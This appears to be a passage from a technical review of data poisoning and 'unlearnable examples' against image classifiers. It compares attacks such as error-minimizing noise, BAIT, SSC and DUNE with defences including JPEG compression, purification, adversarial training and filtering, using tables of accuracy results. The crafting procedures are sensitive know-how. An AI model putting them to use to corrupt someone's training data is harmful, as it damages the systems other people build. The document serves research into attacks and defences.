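| Attack | Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted last layer (target) | 36.71 | 43.50 |
| Poisoned features injected directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Gradient Canceling, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient Canceling, normal-looking images | 2.50 | 4.40 |
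| Decoder | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching, $\beta = 0.25$ | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Same, outliers removed | – | 7.21 |
| Feature matching, $\beta = 0.1$ | 12.44 | 33.45 |
| Same, outliers removed | – | 6.65 |

Most of the 21.53-point drop came from 181 outliers among the 1,500 poisoned images. After Lu and colleagues removed them, the drop was 7.21 points. Loosening the penalty to $\beta = 0.1$ produced more outliers and, after their removal, slightly less damage. The version with the stricter penalty still beat constrained Gradient Canceling, so working in stages helps.

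Lu and colleagues conclude that transfer to a new dataset is easier to poison than training on the pretraining dataset, but the evidence is mixed. Without outliers, feature matching lowered accuracy by 7.21 points in one case and 6.30 in the other, and the two tests also differed in network, pretraining method and image size. In a further test on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images labelled by whether they contain tumour cells, the attack lowered accuracy by 15.33 points, compared with 6.69 on CIFAR-100. They attribute the larger drop to how different tissue looks from the photographs in ImageNet, but the task also had only two classes and 5,000 training images.

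One likely reason the third stage is so hard is that the second stage can produce features that no image could have. For example, a ResNet's features are averages of non-negative values, but the objective allows negative features. Another likely reason is that a point's gradient depends on its label. If the starting image belongs to a different class from the one assumed in the second stage, the point no longer cancels the gradient it was meant to cancel.

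These results are much weaker than those of the feature collision attack, where one poisoned image fooled a network with a frozen extractor every time. In that test, the last layer had more trainable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit the poisoned image without disturbing its predictions for the others. The attacks on CIFAR-10 have to worsen predictions across all classes, and the last layer there has only 5,130 or 20,490 weights for 50,000 clean images.

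### Error-minimizing noise on good features

Lu and colleagues used error-minimizing noise (EMN) to test whether an attacker who can perturb every training image does better. For linear-head training, they crafted the noise against the same frozen extractor. The from-scratch figures are the ones Huang and colleagues reported.

| Victim's training | ResNet-18: clean → EMN | ResNet-50: clean → EMN |
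|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.42% → 18.89% |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.22% → 68.79% | 95.09% → 66.05% |
| Linear head | 89.71% → 82.16% | 93.03% → 85.15% |

So perturbing all 50,000 images cost a linear head about as much accuracy as injecting 1,500 images by feature matching.

A one-feature example suggests why. Suppose a frozen extractor gives every cat a value of +1 and every dog −1. Error-minimizing noise makes each image easier to classify, so it might move cats to +1.5 and dogs to −1.5. The last layer then learns that positive means "cat", which also holds for clean images. To do harm, the noise would have to push cats to −0.5 and dogs to +0.5 while the labels stayed the same. The last layer would then learn the rule backwards and misclassify every clean image.

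Adversarial poisoning pushes images in this second way, but Lu and colleagues did not test it. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) provides related evidence. It examined Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter a person's photos so that a face recogniser fails to identify them. The recogniser's error rate was at least 93% when the victim used a linear head on a frozen extractor, and 73–77% when the victim tuned the whole network or looked for the nearest match among stored features. These tools protect one user at a time, so the results are only weak evidence about attacks on a whole classifier. But they show that freezing the extractor does not protect against noise aimed at the extractor itself.

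A victim can also pretrain on the poisoned images without using their labels. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that error-minimizing noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.8% to 14.7% in ordinary training, but by only 0.2 points when the network learned its features by contrastive learning. The noise has little effect there because it works by predicting the labels, which contrastive learning doesn't train the network to do. The paper's own method, TUE, is designed to disrupt both kinds of training.

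### Full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, so the network can learn the noise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested whether it does by fully fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained networks on perturbed images. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five runs. GUE treats the contest between attacker and victim as a Stackelberg game and trains a generator to produce the noise. BAIT is Li and colleagues' own attack.

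| Noise | ResNet-18, from scratch | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | VGG-11, fine-tuned | DenseNet-121, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% | 86.48% | 88.39% | 87.17% |
| EMN | 16.42% | 61.82% | 57.54% | 80.90% | 63.31% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% | 85.68% | 87.67% | 86.30% |
| Robust EMN | 15.18% | 74.46% | 85.06% | 63.32% | 61.05% |
| Synthetic perturbations | 13.54% | 54.20% | 65.00% | 55.63% | 62.66% |
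| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% | 71.42% | 45.77% | 72.31% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 14.82% | 22.14% | 20.32% |

The most striking case is TUE, which was one of the strongest attacks on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch but lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned one by less than 2 points. GUE still seems to work on a pretrained ResNet-18, but not on the other pretrained networks.

The clean baseline of 84.10% is low compared with the 95% reached by Lu and colleagues' fully fine-tuned networks and by a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Li and colleagues used a small learning rate of 0.001, which tends to keep the weights near their pretrained values. This may help the victim resist the noise but reduce its accuracy. EMN still left Lu and colleagues' better-trained networks at 66–69% accuracy, so the broad finding does not depend on the small learning rate.

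Two experiments point to the pretrained weights as the cause. In the first, Li and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-18 and replaced its layers with randomly initialised ones, a group at a time, until nothing pretrained was left. Accuracy after training on perturbed data fell steadily along the way. In the second, they measured how far the weights travelled during training by adding up the distance covered in each pass over the data:

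$$v_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \|w_i - w_{i-1}\|$$

When the network started from random weights, training on EMN data moved its weights much less than training on clean data did, as one would expect if the errors vanish once the network has learned the noise. With a pretrained network, both kinds of data moved the weights about equally far. Accuracy on clean test images rose together with training accuracy, so a good part of this movement went into learning the real content. The distance alone would not show this, since learning the noise could also have moved the weights.

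The shortcut explanation can account for this. A pretrained network already has useful features, so its last layer can learn to predict many labels from them within a few updates. The errors then shrink, and so does the gradient that would have taught the network to detect the noise. A network trained from scratch learns the noise first, and the same effect then keeps it from learning about objects.

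### BAIT: noise that has to beat the picture

With error-minimizing noise, the attacker adds truck noise to pictures of trucks. A pretrained surrogate would probably classify those pictures as trucks anyway, so the noise never has to override what the picture shows. BAIT, short for "Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets", requires the noise to work on pictures of a different class, so the noise for "truck" has to make the surrogate classify a cat as a truck.

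Let $x_i$ be an image of class $i$ and $\delta_j$ the noise pattern for another class $j$. The attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(x_i+\delta_j,\; j;\; w'\big), \qquad w' = w - \alpha\,\nabla_w L\big(x_i+\delta_i,\; i;\; w\big)$$

In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. Copy the surrogate and give the copy one ordinary training update on images that carry their own class's noise and true labels. This imitates the victim.
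2. Put another class's noise on each image, and change the noise so that the updated copy predicts the noise's class instead of the picture's.
3. Update the real surrogate on images with the new noise and their true labels, then repeat.

Like DeepConfuse, BAIT looks one update ahead and uses a generator to make the noise. It averages the generator's outputs over each class to get one pattern per class. The wrong classes in step 2 get harder over time, starting with the class the surrogate rates most likely after the true one, then random classes, and finally the least likely class. Training with only the first kind left the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 23.68%, and adding the other two lowered it to 14.40%.

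The mismatch exists only during crafting. In the published dataset, truck noise is on truck images, and every label is correct. This differs from class-targeted adversarial poisoning, where images labelled "cat" carry features of frogs.

BAIT does not seem to work by destroying what the network learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on BAIT data lowered a network's accuracy on its original ImageNet task by 55.35 points, but fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 lowered it by almost as much, 55.28 points, because networks tend to lose accuracy on old tasks when they learn new ones.

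The 14.40% figure comes from a test that favoured the attacker, whose surrogate started from the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 as the victim. Other tests suggest that BAIT doesn't need such a close match. On CIFAR-10, a victim pretrained on CIFAR-100 scored 20.58%, and one pretrained on SVHN scored 9.75%. On CIFAR-100, a surrogate with random weights worked nearly as well as a pretrained one, with the victim scoring 22.83% instead of 20.77%. A pretrained surrogate barely helped some older attacks. The victim's score fell from 61.82% to 59.84% with EMN and from 82.72% to 82.65% with TUE, though it dropped from 74.46% to 56.08% with robust EMN. The objective used to craft the noise apparently matters more than which weights the attacker uses.

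BAIT also transfers to harder data, though less completely. With noise crafted on CIFAR-10, a fine-tuned ResNet-18 scored 24.91% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower under BAIT, and 44–48% under five older attacks. All of these scores are far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing.

An attacker using BAIT still needs to perturb all the training data. When 90% of CIFAR-10 carried BAIT noise and the other 10% was clean, the fine-tuned network reached 71.88% accuracy, slightly above the 67.57% it reached when fine-tuned on the clean 10% alone.

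### Freezing only some layers

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* tests victims who freeze part of a pretrained network. A ResNet-18 has four main blocks between its first convolution and its last layer. The paper compares training from scratch with freezing one or two of these blocks at ImageNet-pretrained values and training the rest of the network on perturbed CIFAR-10.

| Noise | From scratch | Blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Block 1 frozen | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen |
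|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40% | 93.42% | 95.21% | 90.54% |
| EMN | 18.47% | 43.15% | 55.48% | 64.93% |
| Neural tangent attack | 11.83% | 14.57% | 29.34% | 67.12% |
| Robust EMN | 17.25% | 24.83% | 29.38% | 45.76% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 12.41% | 33.61% | 79.27% |

Freezing the first two blocks helped the victim most against every attack. Freezing only the last two helped little against the neural tangent attack and not at all against autoregressive noise. The last two blocks hold most of a ResNet-18's weights, so the number of frozen weights does not explain the difference. Presumably, early blocks that can still change learn to detect the noise and turn it into something the fixed later blocks can pass on.

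Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they froze one block at a time. Freezing either of the first two blocks raised accuracy under several attacks, while freezing either of the last two lowered it. Freezing the first block removed much of GUE's effect, which suggests that its success against a fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 depended on changes to the earliest layers.

### Do early layers filter out the noise?

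The explanation in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* is that pretrained early layers act as a filter. Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies, meaning broad shapes and gradual changes of colour. The noise is relatively stronger in middle and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. If the early layers respond mainly to the patterns of natural images, they pass on little of the noise. The paper measures this as the relative change in a layer's output $\Phi$:

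$$\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|}{\|\Phi(x)\|}$$

This ratio grew from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch on perturbed data. It stayed small when the early layers were frozen, and the features of clean and perturbed images had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two blocks.

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, removed the high frequencies from perturbed images before training from scratch, and several existing kinds of noise lost much of their effect. On SVHN, with only the lowest frequencies left, networks reached more than 60% accuracy under most of the attacks tested.

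The filter account is plausible but probably not complete. A network trained from scratch on noisy images has learned to detect the noise, so its layers amplify it. A frozen layer was never trained on the noise and would respond weakly to it whatever its frequency. The same paper tried to strengthen the filter by attaching small classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, which pushed those layers to pick out features that predict labels. This made victims more accurate. For a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, accuracy under EMN rose from 57.71% to 72.04%. That fits the filter account, but it also fits the simpler idea that better features for real objects let the victim learn the objects before it learns the noise.

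Frozen layers can pass on noise designed for them. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* crafted error-minimizing noise on the victim's own ImageNet weights, with the first convolution and first block frozen. This noise reduced accuracy to 28.19% even when the victim froze the first two blocks. But when the victim used other weights, including newer ImageNet weights and CIFAR-100 weights, accuracy was at least 45%.

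### Camouflage for unknown weights

The paper's remedy, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), tries to avoid this dependence on one set of weights. It crafts the noise in alternation with a surrogate, as error-minimizing noise does, but adds a penalty to the surrogate's training:

$$L(x+\delta,\,y;\,w) + \lambda\,\big\|\text{Gram}\big(g_w(x+\delta)\big)-\text{Gram}\big(g_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\big\|^2$$

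Here $g_w$ is the output of the surrogate's early layers and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is that of a frozen reference network. Each layer produces many channels, each a map of where a certain pattern occurs in the image. The Gram matrix measures how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places, so it describes textures without specifying where they are.

The paper describes this as making the noise resemble natural image content. But in the written procedure, the penalty acts on the surrogate's weights, and the noise is only adjusted to lower the classification loss. The penalty stops the surrogate's early layers from turning into noise detectors. The noise then has to work through layers that behave like pretrained ones, but it isn't tied to their exact weights.

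SSC clearly outperformed older attacks on pretrained victims, but these victims still learned a fair amount, whereas a victim trained from scratch reached only 12.34% accuracy under SSC. On CIFAR-10 with early layers frozen, a victim pretrained on ImageNet reached 32.96% under SSC, compared with 46.88% under the best of seven older attacks. The corresponding figures, again using the best older attack in each case, were 22.68% and 32.75% with TinyImageNet pretraining, and 38.27% and 49.82% with CIFAR-100 pretraining. For other architectures pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy under SSC ranged from 27.95% (DenseNet-121) to 42.17% (VGG-11).

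It is not quite clear how much of the network was frozen in these tests. The paper says the first convolution and the first block were, but its EMN figure of 65.19% is much closer to the earlier result with two blocks frozen. It is also unclear whether SSC or BAIT is the better attack, because neither paper tested the other's method.

### What the attacker has to know

The owner of a photo cannot know whether a future scraper will fine-tune the whole network, freeze a few blocks or train only the last layer. BAIT and SSC reduce the need to guess the pretrained weights, but in the published tests the victim always trained at least part of the extractor. A victim who notices that fine-tuning has failed could still switch to training only a linear head, and the evidence so far suggests this would work unless the noise targets the extractor.

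| Victim's training | Attack | What the attacker must know | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | Feature matching, 3% injected | Clean training data, exact extractor, training procedure | Costs 6–7 points if the images look normal |
| Linear head | EMN on every image | Images, labels, exact extractor | 82–85% accuracy |
| Partly frozen | EMN crafted on pretrained weights | Images, labels, exact pretrained weights | 28%, or at least 45% if the weights differ |
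| Partly frozen | SSC | Images, labels | 23–38%, depending on the victim's pretraining |
| Full fine-tuning | BAIT | Images, labels | 14% with matching weights, 10–21% with others |

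## What defeats these attacks?

Besides starting from pretrained weights, a victim who suspects poisoning can alter the images before training or change the training itself. If only some images are poisoned, the victim can also try to find and remove those images.

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested nine attacks against many such defences under one training procedure. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on fully poisoned data. The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in each image.

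| Poison | No defence | Blur | Greyscale | JPEG | UEraser | AVATAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 20.78% | 14.71% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 93.61% | 75.62% | 82.51% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 17.47% | 21.80% | 92.27% | 85.44% | 92.43% | 82.42% | 77.46% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 6.27% | 7.88% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.05% | 87.75% | 79.92% |
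| DeepConfuse | 15.19% | 16.10% | 85.55% | 83.57% | 92.17% | 82.10% | 76.85% |
| Neural tangent attack | 22.76% | 19.95% | 70.41% | 68.72% | 86.78% | 86.22% | 69.70% |
| Synthetic perturbations | 13.06% | 18.61% | 64.70% | 80.14% | 92.83% | 76.90% | 81.38% |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.74% | 13.83% | 35.17% | 84.75% | 90.12% | 88.60% | 81.15% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 14.69% | 13.38% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 77.99% | 66.16% | 14.95% |

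So by 2023 a trainer who tried two or three of these could get a usable classifier out of any of the poisoned datasets.

### Compression and greyscale

The cheapest defences come from *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, which proposed saving the poisoned images as low-quality JPEGs or converting them to greyscale.

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a mix of 64 wave patterns, from flat brightness to fine checks. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Random brightness noise of ±8 spreads over all 64 patterns and changes the strength of each by about 8. At quality 10, the standard steps for brightness are 50 or more, so any strength between −25 and 25 becomes zero. The noise vanishes unless a pattern's original strength was close to a rounding boundary. For example, with a step of 50, a strength of 24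 would round to 0, but 24 + 8 = 32 rounds up to 50.

The rounding also removes fine detail from the picture. When Zhu and colleagues trained on compressed clean images, accuracy fell from 94.45% to 82.71%. Training on compressed images with error-minimizing noise gave 82.78%, so the remaining loss here comes from compression rather than the poison. The loss depends on the quality setting, with clean accuracy ranging from 78.52% at quality 6 to 88.17% at quality 30.

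Converting an image to greyscale replaces the three colour values of each pixel with a weighted sum, usually 0.299 of the red, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. If the noise raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4, the sum changes by only 0.04. The conversion therefore works against noise that relies on colour differences, such as most error-minimizing noise. It does little against adversarial poisoning or autoregressive noise, whose fine patterns remain after the conversion.

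Blurring the poisoned images does not help and may do harm. In March 2021, Fowl and colleagues tried Gaussian smoothing on images poisoned with gradient alignment, and accuracy fell from 44.82% to 24.26%. Blur removes detail from the objects, which may leave the network more dependent on the broad patterns in the poison. The blur itself may account for part of the fall, but the comparison had no run on blurred clean images to test this. Adding random noise as strong as the poison raised accuracy slightly, to 48.36%.

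Compression is less effective on harder data. In tests by Qin and colleagues, JPEG raised accuracy to only 32–41% on 100 ImageNet classes. Compression also works less well against stronger noise. When they doubled the bound for error-minimizing noise to 16/255, accuracy after JPEG fell from 80.72% to 55.96%.

TensorClog needs a different defense because its perturbations shrink features. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length before the last layer should undo much of the effect. This is an inference from how the attack works, and rescaling would not help if the perturbations had also made different classes look alike to the feature extractor.

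### Purification

Generative models can remove the perturbation with less damage to the picture. AVATAR adds enough random noise to each image to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. Because the diffusion model has learned what natural pictures look like, it tends to restore the subject of the picture but not the perturbation. D-VAE instead uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code.

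The table shows more recent results from Zhu and colleagues, again for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Stable error-minimizing noise is a later variant of robust error-minimizing noise. The last row shows their own attack, which lowers mutual information.

| Poison | No defence | Compression | AVATAR | D-VAE | UEraser | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 82.71% | 89.15% | 93.29% | 93.28% | 88.82% |
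| Error-minimizing noise | 24.17% | 82.78% | 86.62% | 91.42% | 91.41% | 71.70% |
| Neural tangent attack | 23.11% | 80.84% | 85.13% | 89.21% | 93.39% | 78.14% |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 82.79% | 88.38% | 91.11% | 93.32% | 84.69% |
| GUE | 12.04% | 83.10% | 86.63% | 90.58% | 85.39% | 86.96% |
| TUE | 11.25% | 82.61% | 88.72% | 91.49% | 92.60% | 85.28% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 22.94% | 82.59% | 86.28% | 86.38% | 69.63% | 29.61% |
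| Stable error-minimizing noise | 14.78% | 81.86% | 87.30% | 88.55% | 70.53% | 23.72% |
| Mutual-information attack | 9.95% | 81.35% | 86.18% | 84.86% | 67.14% | 19.29% |

Compression and AVATAR brought accuracy above 80% against every attack. Even against the most effective attack in this comparison, a victim who chose the right defence reached 86.18% accuracy. AVATAR needs a diffusion model trained on suitable clean pictures, which a scraper may not have for an unusual subject such as medical scans.

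Orthogonal projection, proposed by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, makes direct use of the shortcut explanation. The victim trains a linear classifier on the poisoned images, takes the directions it relies on most, and removes those directions from every image. In the earlier example of cats and dogs marked with a pattern $p$, this means replacing each image $x$ with

$$x - \frac{\langle x, p\rangle}{\|p\|^2}\,p$$

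The pattern disappears completely, and the picture loses only one of its 3,072 dimensions. As expected, this fails when the noise isn't linear, as with robust error-minimizing noise mixed into real pictures. The result for autoregressive noise is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues measured 84.69%, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured 29.45% in a second 2026 comparison, *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*.

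### Adversarial augmentation

Ordinary augmentation barely affects these attacks. Cutting out part of an image, pasting in part of another or blending two images left accuracy between 10% and 28% for all the poisons in the table above. The noise covers the whole image, so some of it always remains after these changes.

UEraser also alters images at random, but more strongly. It makes several versions of each training image, distorting colours and brightness in several ways, and trains on the version with the highest loss. A network that has begun to rely on the noise has a low loss wherever the noise is intact, so the version with the highest loss is likely to be one where the noise no longer indicates the label. This slows the victim's training, because every image has to go through the network several times.

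Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to find the best alterations automatically. Their method, GAA, works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the poisoned images until it predicts their labels from the noise.
2. Freeze it, and search up to 18 operations, such as shearing and blurring, for combinations that raise its loss the most. A penalty discourages changes that would make the object unrecognisable.
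3. Train the victim for 50 passes on the worst of several altered versions of each image.
4. Train for another 150 passes on one randomly altered version of each.

On error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 trained with GAA reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 77.29% for random sampling from the same operations and 83.88% for UEraser's three hand-picked operations. UEraser also did better than GAA on all five other poisons, at 88–90%. GAA did worst on autoregressive noise, at 22.10%, because its search had used error-minimizing noise and the operations it found did not suit autoregressive noise. A new search on the neural tangent attack raised GAA's accuracy on that poison from 54.95% to 85.88%, still below UEraser's 90.21%.

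GAA and random sampling are each reported to have exactly the same accuracy on class-targeted adversarial poisoning as on error-minimizing noise, which looks like a copying error. When Dang and colleagues skipped step 3, the network fitted its training images well, but its accuracy on clean images stayed near 25%. Choosing the worst version early in training seems to matter more than having a large set of alterations to choose from.

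### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds an attack into each update. The victim first finds the small change to each image that raises the loss most, then updates the weights on the changed images:

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, w)$$

In the cat-and-dog example, the poison adds $0.03p$ to every cat. If the network relies on $p$, the change that raises the loss most is to subtract $0.03p$, which leaves the original cat. The victim can always cancel the noise this way if its bound is as large as the attacker's. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that adversarial training with an equal bound minimises an upper limit on the error on clean data, but that limit may be loose, and the worst change for the current network is not always the exact opposite of the noise.

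The table gives their results for different bounds in the victim's training.

| Poison (bound 8/255) | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 92.45% | 89.81% | 87.09% | 84.54% |
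| Robust error-minimizing noise | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| Stable error-minimizing noise | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| Mutual-information attack | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

Full protection lowers clean accuracy by about nine points and makes each update take several times the computation. A victim facing autoregressive noise would do best with the smallest bound, but that bound would fail against most of the other attacks. The one-pixel shortcut evades the defence entirely (see the first table) because it can change a pixel by far more than 8/255.

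### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Differentially private training was designed to stop a model from revealing whether any particular person was in its data. It shortens each image's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise to the sum over a batch of $B$ images:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big) + \text{noise}\right)$$

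Limiting how much each image can affect the model did not help against gradient alignment when Fowl and colleagues tested it. Accuracy was 44.18% with this defence and 44.82% without it. Researchers had hoped that the limit would keep poisoned images from affecting the model much. But when the whole dataset is poisoned, thousands of images push the weights in the same direction, and making each push smaller does not change that direction.

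Clipping gradients and adding noise would probably backfire against TensorClog, because clipping doesn't change gradients that are already small and the noise could swamp them. The method is more promising against injected points. When Gradient Canceling can inject only a few points, it relies on very long poison gradients, which a low enough clipping threshold would rule out. How low the threshold would have to be depends on the lengths of individual clean gradients, which are often much longer than their average.

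### Finding the poison

Many older filters flag training images whose features lie far from the rest. This approach depends on poisoned images being rare and having unusual features. Fowl and colleagues point out that neither condition holds when every image is perturbed, because there are no clean images to compare with.

Detection is more plausible when clean and perturbed images are mixed. *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (2024) treats it as classifying each image as clean or perturbed. One possible clue is a training loss that falls unusually fast. But removing the perturbed images gains the victim little, because networks trained on the mixture already do about as well as networks trained on only its clean images. A detector is more useful as a warning that a whole batch of scraped images needs purifying.

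Filters matter more against injected points, because those can reduce a model's accuracy even when it has plenty of clean data. A simple range check stops poison with extreme pixel values, but normal-looking poison is harder to find.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that needs only a few checked examples. For CIFAR-10, the filter used 22: two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons. It uses a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 to measure how similar each remaining image is to these 22. It discards an image if poisons make up at least half of the 22 when each is weighted by its similarity to that image.

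SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test of targeted attacks without triggers, and discarded under 2% of the training set. It cut the success rate of the Gradient Matching attack from 75–100% to 0–5%. Another filter, EPIC, cut it to 5–10% but discarded about 40% of the images. When networks were trained from scratch, SAGE lowered accuracy on other images by about five points. Removing so little data can hardly explain that drop, since accuracy fell by a similar amount with a filter that discarded only about 200 images. The training procedure for the filtered data probably differed in some other way.

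Han and colleagues tested only targeted and backdoor attacks. In the targeted tests, all the poisons came from one class, so two examples could represent them. An indiscriminate attacker would spread the poisons over many classes, and the victim might need confirmed poisons from each. Those are hard to get. In a study that Han and colleagues cite, professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons with correct labels and small changes.

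### Noise built to survive defences

An attacker who expects a defence can include it in the crafting procedure. If the victim will apply some transformation $t$, such as compression or a random crop, the attacker looks for noise that still lowers the loss afterwards:

$$\min_w \min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_t\, L\big(t(x+\delta),\, y;\, w\big)$$

Robust error-minimizing noise follows this plan for adversarial training. The crafting procedure adds the change that would raise the surrogate's loss most, then adjusts the noise so that the label is still easy to predict. The results above show the limits of preparing for one defence, since the noise withstood adversarial training with bounds up to about half its own, but compression removed it.

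*ARMOR* (2025) prepares for augmentation instead. The attacker can't see the victim's training, so the method selects augmentations for the surrogate that should substitute for the victim's. It also adds a module that relates distant parts of an image. The paper reports that its noise withstands adversarial training too. Cai and colleagues spread their noise over all frequencies so that filters can't remove it without also removing the picture. Of the methods they compared, theirs caused the lowest accuracy under D-VAE and orthogonal projection. In tests by Li and colleagues, BAIT, which is designed for pretrained victims, kept the accuracy of such models near chance across a wide range of JPEG qualities.

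The most extensive results come from DUNE, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced. The attack adds ordinary noise within 8/255 that moves each image towards another class, and also shifts the red, green and blue values of the whole image by fixed amounts that depend on its class. The colour shift survives JPEG compression because JPEG preserves the average brightness of each block well. Converting images to greyscale weakens the shift but leaves the ordinary noise.

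Neither signal withstands every defence on its own. With only the ordinary noise, a ResNet-18 reached 80.65% accuracy after JPEG compression. With only the colour shift, it reached 64.44% after conversion to greyscale. With both signals, accuracy was 13.26% without a defence, 28.88% after JPEG compression, 10.18% after conversion to greyscale and 24.96% with adversarial training.

ECLIPSE, a diffusion-based purification method, worked better, raising accuracy to 57.49%. Accuracy rose to 67.97% when the victim instead adjusted each image's colour channels to a common scale, which removes a constant shift, and then applied JPEG compression. Against older attacks, accuracy reached 79–82% with the same combination.

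There are two reasons to expect DUNE to look weaker when other researchers test it. First, it adds a colour shift to the 8/255 noise, so it changes images more than most of its rivals do, although similarity measures limit how much. Second, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained their victim networks for only 80 passes, while UEraser is slow and other researchers give it 200. They measured 45.83% for UEraser against autoregressive noise, where Qin and colleagues had measured 90.12%. Their 19.55% for UEraser against DUNE may also be too low.

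### What "provably unlearnable" means

Test results can't rule out a better defence, so some researchers have looked for guarantees. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first certificate, an upper limit on the accuracy of any classifier in a defined set.

One experiment tested how close good weights are to bad ones. A ResNet-18 trained on images with error-minimizing noise was retrained on 5–10% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, with its weights allowed to move only a short distance. Accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%. This is no better than training on those clean images alone, but it shows that a useful classifier's weights can be very close to those of a ruined one.

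The owner trains a surrogate on the perturbed data, which gives weights $\hat\theta$. The certificate then covers classifiers made in two steps. First, shift $\hat\theta$ by any amount $v$ of length at most $\eta$. Then add random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. The owner certifies an accuracy $a$ such that

$$\Pr_{\varepsilon}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat\theta + v + \varepsilon) \le a\big] \;\ge\; q \qquad \text{for every } \|v\| \le \eta$$

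A guarantee is possible because shifting Gaussian noise by a limited distance changes the probability of any event by a limited amount. The shift can raise a probability $p$ to at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \eta/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the owner adds noise to $\hat\theta$ many times and estimates that accuracy exceeds 20% in 0.1% of cases. If $\eta$ equals $\sigma$, the probability after any permitted shift is at most 1.8%. The owner can certify 20% as an upper limit on accuracy with $q$ at about 98%, apart from a small allowance for sampling error.

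The certificate applies to any victim whose trained weights fall in the covered set, however they trained. But that set contains only networks with the surrogate's architecture and weights close to the surrogate's. A victim who uses a different architecture is outside it. A victim who starts from other random weights or purifies the images first is very likely outside it too, since their training would normally end far from the surrogate's weights. Even within the set, the guarantee covers randomly drawn weights, so an unusually good classifier could still exist there.

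Wang, Xue and colleagues distinguish the attackers they can certify against from attackers in general, and they aim to enlarge the first group. They also designed noise that lowers the certified accuracy by up to 18.9% on ImageNet compared with earlier noise.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) presents a different method, which perturbs images to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. Adding its perturbed images to a clean half of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 91.16% to 69.68%. In the mixing tests described earlier, adversarially poisoned images in the same proportion lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

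No such proof can cover every training procedure. If people can recognise the cat in a published picture, the picture still contains the information needed to label it, and a training procedure that relies on the same features as people do could use that information.

### The trainer moves last

Data owners can't change their protective noise once they upload it, while trainers can wait for better tools. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify this as the point where claims of protection most often fail. They find that most methods have been tested only against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all.

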